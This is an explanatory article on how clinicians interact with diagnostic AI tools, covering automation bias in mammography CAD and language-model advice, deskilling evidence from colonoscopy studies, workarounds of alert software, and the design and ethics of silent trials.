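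If the tool in the example had a sensitivity of 95% instead of 60%, the formula shows that the team would catch about 87% of problems, even if the user still found only 39% of those the tool missed. A very good tool can therefore help on balance while making its users much worse at catching its errors. That may be acceptable in breast screening, but it would be more worrying where the problems a tool misses are also the most dangerous.

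### Computer-aided detection in mammography

This has happened before in breast screening, with an older technology called computer-aided detection, or CAD. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs attention. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using the software on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

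Early results were promising. In Freer and Ulissey's study of 12,860 women, radiologists first read each mammogram alone, then immediately looked again at the areas the software had marked. CancerNetwork reported that they found 41 cancers alone and another 8 with the software's help, an increase of about 20%. Freer and Ulissey found that the share of women called back for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reported an increase from 105 cancers to 113 in a similar comparison.

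This design could hardly have shown that CAD causes missed cancers. The radiologists recorded their own findings before they saw the marks, so the number of cancers detected could only stay the same or go up. If a radiologist was less careful on the first reading because the software would check it, any cancer found on the second look would even be credited to the software.

Another early estimate came close to the naive sum. Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, started with 500 cancers, of which radiologists had found 377. They credited the software with 80 of the missed cancers and estimated that radiologists using it would find 457, raising sensitivity from 75% to 91%. This assumes that radiologists would act on the software's marks in all 80 cases and still find the original 377.

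Two large studies later examined CAD in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 130,000 read without it.

| Study and condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
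|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| Fenton, after CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman, without CAD | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Lehman, with CAD | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase could easily have been due to chance, because the study included only 156 cancers after adoption. A follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms found no change in sensitivity and a small fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, according to NEJM Clinician. Lehman and colleagues found no benefit on any measure of accuracy, even when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. They estimated that American insurers and patients were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

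Lehman and colleagues also looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Reliance on the software to find cancers could explain the difference, but the evidence is weak. These radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, which left few cancers in the group read without it, and they may have chosen to use CAD on harder cases. The researchers advised caution about this result.

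Neither study assigned mammograms to CAD at random. A British trial that did had more favourable results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to the two readers usually used in Britain. But the trial compared CAD with a second reader, while the question in the United States was whether CAD helps a radiologist who would otherwise work alone.

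Robert Nishikawa, who has studied CAD for many years, argued that many evaluations used the wrong measure. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS* reports his argument that researchers should measure how many of the cancers radiologists miss CAD helps them find. Cancer is so rare in screening that a modest benefit is hard to detect in overall figures, which is a good reason not to conclude that CAD never helped anyone. This doesn't justify the early predictions, though, because a 20% increase in cancers found should have been visible among hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

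### Why radiologists dismissed correct marks

The number of false marks partly explains CAD's disappointing results. Lehman and colleagues worked through an optimistic case in which the software helps find one extra cancer per thousand women. To find that cancer, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

In *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa's team tested how well radiologists pick out the software's correct marks. Eight radiologists read 300 sets of mammograms, including 66 with cancers that other radiologists had missed in practice. On average, they ignored 71% of the correct marks. With the software, their sensitivity still rose by about 10%, but they also called back about 12% more women.

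That result can't be used directly as *a* in the formula, because *a* includes problems that the user would have found without the flag. In the earlier example, the user alone finds 71% of the flagged problems, so a value of 0.90 for *a* means that the user accepts about two-thirds of the flags for the other 29%. If the user accepted only 29% of those flags, as in Nishikawa's experiment, *a* would be about 0.79 and the team would catch 63% of problems instead of 70%.

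The radiologists seem to have looked at many of the correct marks and judged them to be false, which is different from alert fatigue. They were taking part in an experiment about the software, so they were presumably paying attention to its marks. Fatigue could add to the problem in daily work, but these figures don't measure it. Health Imaging's *AJR* quotes the team's estimate that a radiologist who recognises a third of the correct marks may need to read several thousand mammograms before finding CAD useful. A radiologist could reasonably lose interest well before then.

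Doctors also ignore correct advice from language models. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did very well. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' performance. Doctors using the AI still were not clearly better than the AI alone in that trial.

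### A trial of erroneous advice

Users may also accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested this with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

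The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for choosing the right leading diagnosis. These averages appear to include the three cases without inserted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases would have been about twice as large. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how often that particular model makes mistakes.

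The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have learned that AI makes mistakes. According to its registration, titled *Trust or Verify?*, both groups had access to the model, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without it. The trial also did not include untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

The apparent size of the harm also depends on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that a wrong AI answer led pathologists into an error in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the cases where it could have. The 0.2% figure is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to use the model, but the 10% figure is a better guide to whether pathologists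 can be relied on to catch its mistakes.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, the figures were 82% and 46%.

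A hospital might also explain a tool's output to users to help them spot its mistakes, but the evidence on this is mixed. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

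Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, reported a more encouraging result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and 30% of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong by one category. When the radiologists first read with the AI, without heatmaps, they followed 36% of the wrong recommendations. With heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, they followed 18%. But all six read the mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart, so they may have improved partly through practice with the cases or the AI.

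Citations can mislead as well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor's response depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the model:

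| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted the model's correct answer after being wrong | Kept own correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 77% | 35% |
| None supports it | 34% | 92% |

The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have concerned harder questions, on which doctors were less sure. The right-hand column also covers only 48 decisions. Still, the results suggest that an apparently relevant source can make doctors more receptive to both good and bad advice. To tell good advice from bad, a doctor would have to notice when a source doesn't support the answer.

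Many researchers recommend that users decide before they see the tool's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring, or sticking too closely to someone else's answer. His own experiment gives this little support. The radiologists followed 36% of the wrong recommendations when they saw them first, and changed their assessment to match 34% when they saw them after their own reading. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and still gave up some correct answers.

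Deciding before seeing the tool's output may help more when the danger is trusting the absence of a warning. A radiologist who has searched the whole image before learning whether the tool marked anything can't treat a lack of marks as a reason to stop early. This only helps if the first search is careful, and someone who expects a second look may search less carefully. None of these experiments compared deciding before and after seeing the output for problems the tool had missed, so how much deciding first helps with those problems remains uncertain.

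One of the more promising results came from giving users better information about when to doubt the tool. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating produced by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

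The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The coloured light is itself an oversight tool and can fail in the same ways. A doctor may ignore a correct red light, or stop checking when the light is green. Other models may detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than errors that several models would make for the same reason. If the light is green on a shared error, the doctor could become more confident in the wrong answer.

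Developers can also lower the tool's threshold, which raises s in the formula and leaves fewer problems for the user to find unaided. The Nottingham team suggests that companies prioritise reducing missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But the team also found that reading took longer with more marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more, and warned against adding more. CAD is an example of the risk of using a tool with many false marks in routine screening. A lower threshold will help only if users can still recognise the additional correct flags among the false ones.

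## How users change after months of working with a tool

Most experiments on automation bias last one sitting or a few. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes with ChatGPT's recommendations, and the Nottingham readers used the AI on 60 mammograms. Hospitals keep a tool for years, during which users learn how often it is wrong, form habits around it and may find ways to avoid its interruptions. In the formula for team sensitivity, the chance that a user acts on a correct flag (*a*) and the chance that a user finds an unflagged problem (*u0*) can both change after launch. The share of problems that users would find without the tool (*u*), which is the benchmark for deciding whether the tool helps, can change too. A short study measures these quantities once, often before users have settled into a routine.

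### Four kinds of change

Suppose a hospital's software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together, and the number of warnings halves within six months. The doctors may have learned to avoid the error. To check, the hospital could ask pharmacists who can't see the warnings to review doctors' first drafts of prescriptions from before the launch and from later months. If doctors have learned, fewer of the later drafts will contain dangerous combinations, and the improvement should last for some time after the hospital turns the software off.

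The number of warnings would also halve if doctors left a patient's existing drugs off the record, or ordered the second drug through a form that the software doesn't check. Patients would still receive both drugs. To detect this, the hospital needs a source that the doctors don't control, such as the pharmacy's dispensing records. If a tool uses a numerical score, a cluster of values just under the threshold after launch is a useful clue that users are working around it, though it can have other causes. Initial red alerts fell at Kenyan clinics that used a tool called AI Consult, and a count of alerts alone would leave the same doubt about why.

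Users may also defer more to the tool, accepting more of its output whether or not it is right. People who supervise AI agents may be doing this when they turn to automatic approval. To detect this change, researchers need experts who haven't seen the tool's output to decide the right answer for each case. They can then track how often users accept correct flags, accept false flags and find problems the tool missed. Users who have learned when to trust the tool will accept more correct flags but few extra false ones. Users who are merely deferring will also accept many more false flags and will probably find fewer of the problems the tool missed.

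Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability, shows only when people work without the tool. Researchers can test the same users without it on similar cases before the launch and again months later. They can also test colleagues who never had the tool, because skills and patients change for other reasons too. A doctor who does badly on an occasional day without the tool may only be out of the habit of searching carefully. If the doctor still does badly months after the hospital has removed the tool, a loss of ability is more likely.

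### Five years of flags for blood clots

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists at an American health system that introduced a tool to check chest scans for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. They collected 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites, which adopted the tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with an image of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

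Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout. A study that covered only the first year would therefore have measured a 70% acceptance rate for positive findings and missed the rise to 88%.

On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the gap is little evidence about trust, because a radiologist who never made a mistake would show a similar one. About 10% of the scans showed a clot. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag about 11% of such scans, which is close to the actual figure. About 83% of its flags and 99% of its negative results would be correct,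 and a perfect radiologist would agree with those same shares.

The fall in rejections is harder to interpret. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the tool was usually right, or they may have slipped into automation bias. To tell which, researchers would need to know which flags were correct, but the recorded diagnosis is the radiologist's own, made with the tool's result available. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags are correct:

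| Period | Correct flags accepted (of 85) | False flags accepted (of 15) | Flags rejected (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 85 | 3 | 12 |
| Second year, if radiologists deferred | 75 | 13 | 12 |

The rejection rate is 12% whether radiologists learned or deferred. If they learned, they now catch 15 more embolisms and wrongly diagnose 3 patients. If they deferred, they catch 5 more and wrongly diagnose 13, who may receive blood thinners they don't need.

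The fall could also have other causes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have encouraged agreement with the tool to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. The group of radiologists also changed. On average, each radiologist read these scans in only about 20 different months while the tool was in use, so some of the fall may reflect turnover rather than individual radiologists changing how they responded to the tool.

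Follow-up scans offer a partial check on whether radiologists were right to reject flags. The reported percentages imply that only 26 patients had a second scan within 30 days of a rejected flag. On the second scan, the tool and the radiologist agreed that 17 of these patients had no clot and that 8 had one. Some of the 8 may have had a clot that the first radiologist missed, but others could have developed one later. Doctors also order second scans for patients who worry them, so these 26 are not typical of all rejected flags. An independent panel could learn more by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from each year.

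The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year of a patient's first scan were 11.7% before the tool and 11.8% with it. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is more than chance would easily explain. But the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so this before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the tool was harmful or safe.

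Overall mortality is also too insensitive to show whether radiologists learned or deferred. The tool flagged about 11% of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% changes the decision on about 2% of all scans. Suppose half of those changes led doctors to treat a real embolism they would otherwise have missed, and treatment cut the risk of death from 30% to 10%. Mortality among all scanned patients would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, little more than the statistical uncertainty in the 30-day figures.

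Even after years with the tool, some radiologists rejected half of its flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Among those who disagreed most (the 95th percentile), the rejection rate fell from about 65% at first to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. Chance probably accounts for part of this spread, because a radiologist who read the median of 5.4 scans a month would see about seven flags a year and could easily reject none of them one year and three the next.

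The health system also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the tool's image of a suspected clot. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the positive findings. Radiologists who rarely looked and those who looked most often each agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the alerts, while those who looked most often were checking them critically. If so, two hospitals could have the same override rate even though radiologists at one bypass the alerts and radiologists at the other check them critically.

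### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by about 8 percentage points.

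In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' work without AI changes after they start using it. Four Polish centres introduced a tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the launch. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the launch to give doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

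The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas after the launch, and they found 8 cancers compared with 6 before, so the additional growths they missed may have been mostly smaller ones. These numbers are too small to be sure.

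This result also raises doubt about the trials that favoured AI. After the launch, the Polish doctors had a detection rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so a comparison within that period makes the tool look helpful. Both rates are lower than the 28.4% from before the launch, although the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. If the same doctors work in both arms of a trial and the tool makes them worse without it, the trial will overstate the benefit. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cautions against applying this explanation to earlier trials without checking whether the doctors in their comparison groups had used AI.

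The study was observational, and several other factors could explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients with symptoms and others on the waiting list. The count covers only these diagnostic procedures, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by less. The suspension could also have changed which patients came, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them.

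The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The two centres with the highest starting detection rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates may simply have returned to normal. Still, the rate fell at all four centres.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. This seems more plausible, because these doctors were still using the AI on other days. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. If these doctors carried that habit over to days without AI, they could miss adenomas they were still able to recognise.

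A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
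|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the researchers concluded that their unaided skill had neither improved nor declined. The doctors found polyps at a higher rate after the AI was taken away than at the start. That difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who performed each procedure. Three of the seven doctors had found fewer polyps from the beginning, and those three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase.

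The Norwegian result is consistent with the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may occur while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and fade once the AI is gone. Their measure also excludes the smallest growths, and the Polish doctors may have done worse on those. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after joining the study, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

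*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI was installed continued to improve without it, and the others showed no significant change. These doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI, so this is evidence against a general and lasting decline. However, the study covers only one hospital, and three years of experience could again have offset a loss of skill.

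A steady detection rate might also hide a change in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. But the study did not assign patients at random, so more of the patients with cancer may have gone to the rooms without AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces cancer or deaths.

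The Polish study remains the main evidence for deskilling in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature and found no other direct evidence. The study gives hospitals good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused the fall or that the doctors lost any ability.

### Changing the record to change the result

There is little evidence that clinicians alter records to control an alert, and what exists comes from simple scores and rules rather than AI. The most direct test took place at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where software advised emergency doctors on whether to order scans for pulmonary embolism. Doctors had to type in the result of a d-dimer test, a blood test that helps rule out clots, and researchers compared their entries with the laboratory's values. Ridley reports in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support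 software* that the entries were accurate more than 90% of the time. In 55 of 1,296 orders, about 4%, a wrong entry kept an alert from appearing.

The researchers did not examine why doctors entered wrong values, so the 55 orders may include mistakes as well as deliberate evasion. At this hospital, doctors therefore entered a false result in this field to avoid an alert in at most 4% of orders. That figure doesn't include other ways of getting around the software, and the comparison can't show whether doctors' behaviour changed over time.

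In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, one nurse described staff choosing a score to get the decision they want. Doctors order restraints only for patients with a high risk score, the nurse explained, so "we might rate them higher than actual". This is a single report with no estimate of how often it happens, and the aim was to prompt an action rather than prevent a warning.

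Danish nurses interviewed for *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* said they needed to modify scores when the official cut-offs didn't match what they saw in the patient. One of the two systems lets nurses adjust the score by their own judgement. A changed score in that system may improve on the formula's, so it isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

Statistics can reveal a suspicious pattern without showing its cause. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* studied flu vaccination among staff in England's National Health Service, where organisations earned payments for reaching set vaccination rates. The reported rates showed a threshold effect at the payment targets. Managers could have manipulated the figures, for example by choosing which staff to count as frontline workers. But an organisation just short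 of the target could also have reached it honestly by vaccinating a few more people, and the reported rates would look the same.

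## Silent trials and small live studies

A tool that does well on stored cases may still fail on live data, as Google's eye-screening tool did when it rejected a fifth of the photographs from Thai clinics. Users may also ignore a tool or rely on it too much. A large trial could reveal these problems, but only after exposing thousands of patients to faults that a smaller test could have found. Medicine therefore has two stages between offline testing and a large trial. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but staff can't see its output. In a small live study, a limited number of users see the output and can act on it while researchers record what happens.

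### Running a tool in silence

A children's hospital in Toronto found a serious fault this way. Kwong and colleagues had trained a model to estimate from an ultrasound scan whether an infant's kidney would need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some infants need surgery, and identifying them can take years of repeated scans and sometimes painful tests. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the stored data.

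A silent trial begins by connecting the tool to the data it would receive in real use. From August to December 2020, a separate research team in Toronto ran the model on the scans from each clinic visit. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London connected its model more closely, by running it on the hospital's own computers. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model ran for six months and predicted how long the child would stay at each of 1,052 admissions. A close connection also tests the data feed, which may break or deliver results late.

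The next step is to hide the tool's output. The Toronto clinicians treated their patients as usual, without seeing the tool's predictions. This protects patients from an untested tool and keeps its predictions from influencing the outcomes used to judge them. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen a high score and operated because of it, the score would have looked correct whether or not the child needed the operation.

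Researchers should also fix the threshold and the criteria for success before they see the results. The Toronto team used earlier data to choose a threshold that would give 90% sensitivity, because the clinicians considered missed obstructions especially harmful. At that threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the silent trial, including 387 that were not obstructed. It therefore had 100% sensitivity and zero specificity, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. A hospital that required only 90% sensitivity would have passed this model, so the criteria also need a limit on false flags.

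Looking for the cause, the team found that the new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and that the obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side. Adjusting for age and side helped very little. The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC of the image-only version rose to 0.84. The stored data had all been in one format, so no test on them could have revealed this fault.

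The researchers had developed the fix by experimenting on these same kidneys, so 0.84 was not an independent result. They retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on later patients, where the AUC was 0.92. They also checked results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group, but specificity varied much more, and its lower bound across groups was only 50%.

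To score the flags, researchers must wait for the outcome and establish it reliably. This is easy for length of stay, because the hospital records when each child goes home. It is harder for surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. It is hardest for problems that staff may never notice, such as mild sepsis. For these, reviewers have to examine patients' records, including those of a sample of unflagged patients. Otherwise, researchers will overlook problems that both the staff and the tool missed, and will overstate the tool's sensitivity.

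*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent trial in which an AI system read clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to cancer treatment and was judged against human review. The system's severity grades matched the reviewers' in 62% of 884 notes, and its judgements about what had caused the reactions matched in 87%. The system performed worse than it had on stored notes, which the researchers attributed to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

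A silent trial can also show whether a tool is practical. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking whether the required data arrive reliably, how much is missing, how long the tool takes and how many alerts it produces. The Toronto model needed less than a minute for a prediction. For a ward alert, the number of flags may matter more. If a tool would produce 12 flags in a nurse's shift and each takes five minutes to check, the hospital can see in advance that the nurse would spend an hour on them. It can then choose a higher threshold and test that on later cases. Thresholds need local testing because the right one can differ greatly between hospitals, as it did for the revised Epic model.

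### What a hidden tool cannot show

A silent trial measures the share of problems the tool flags, which is *s* in the formula for team sensitivity. Because staff work without the tool during the trial, it can also measure *u*, the share they find unaided, and show which problems both find. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases and staff recognise 80 of them in time. If the tool gives an early flag for 15 of the other 20, it could raise the total to at most 95. If it flags only 2 of them, the hospital can abandon the tool before staff receive any alerts from it.

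Whether the team would come close to 95 depends on *a*, the chance that users act on a correct flag, and *u0*, the chance that they find a problem when no flag appears. Users don't see flags during a silent trial, so it cannot measure either chance, however long it runs, or detect alert fatigue, automation bias or workarounds. Researchers could show clinicians some saved flags afterwards and ask what they would have done, but their answers may not match what they would do on a busy shift.

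Readers can easily miss this limit because researchers call both silent trials and live studies "prospective", meaning they follow new cases as they arrive. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* warns that people often cite studies of very different designs as if they supported the same claims about clinical use. A prospective study in which clinicians don't see the tool's output is good evidence of its accuracy at that hospital, but it can't show whether the tool benefits patients.

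### What silent trials have measured

Few developers test their models in real time. Among the studies reviewed in *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, 96 (83%) used only past records. Another 17 tested a model on later patients, and three of those 17 did so in real time.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. The trials focused almost entirely on technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and predictive values. Far fewer trials checked the tool's output against what was clinically true of the patients at that site, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they checked. Trial teams also paid relatively little attention to the people who would use the tool or how they would interact with it.

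The missing clinical checks are the more serious problem. In a silent trial, researchers can compute an AUC from whatever label is in the hospital's database, but the result is only as reliable as that label. Epic's first sepsis model was trained on billing codes, and a silent trial that used the same codes might not have revealed a problem. The lack of attention to users is more excusable because researchers can't observe users' responses in a silent trial, but they can still ask users what they need and whether the display makes sense.

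No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is developing some. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced the group and argued that hospitals should use silent trials for more than measuring accuracy. A silent trial can also help a hospital choose thresholds, test data security, see how the tool fits into daily work, check for unfairness to local groups and involve patients.

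The Toronto team gave families a questionnaire, and 34 of the 44 who replied said their main concern was whether their child would need surgery, which is the question the model addresses. About two-thirds supported using AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor, and the team considered this when planning how to explain the tool. The questionnaire was small and unvalidated, but it cost little and gave the team information about families' views that accuracy measures could not provide.

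McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The Toronto file formats are a good argument for this, because they show that a model can fail for a reason that exists only at one hospital. However, a hospital needs about 60 real cases to estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, and one that sees two a month would have to wait two and a half years. Small hospitals would probably have to pool their results, or check only the data feed and the number of flags locally and rely on larger hospitals to measure accuracy.

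### When nobody passes on a warning

A tool whose output is hidden from staff may detect that a patient is in danger when they have not noticed, and if the trial follows its plan, nobody will tell them.

The main defence of withholding the flags is that nobody yet knows whether they are right. In the first Toronto trial, passing them on would have meant telling doctors that every kidney was obstructed, which could have led to needless tests and frightened many parents. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would have received without the tool, so on this view they lose nothing they were entitled to.

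This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose that after several months half of a tool's flags have proved correct, and many of those were for patients whose deterioration staff recognised too late. The next hidden flag is then much more than a guess. Researchers could avoid knowing about individual patients by leaving the results unopened until the outcomes are in. But this wouldn't help the patients, and the researchers would still have chosen a design in which nobody looks at the flags before then.

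Researchers should decide before a silent trial which flags would justify telling staff, and who would check them. The case for disclosure is strong when the danger is grave, someone can quickly confirm it and staff can still prevent the harm. A flag for a lethal drug combination may meet all three conditions, because a pharmacist can check the prescription in a minute, but a sepsis score that is wrong seven times out of eight does not. Researchers should also set an end date, so that a tool that has proved accurate isn't kept from staff just because nobody has decided what to do next.

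Disclosing a flag during a silent trial can distort the results. If a doctor treats a patient because of a disclosed flag and the patient never becomes ill, a correct flag may look false. Researchers can limit this by counting disclosed cases separately. Randomised trials that run a tool unseen for comparison can face the same dilemma over whether to disclose flags. The Saudi sepsis trial ran its tool unseen on some wards, and the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did so in its control group.

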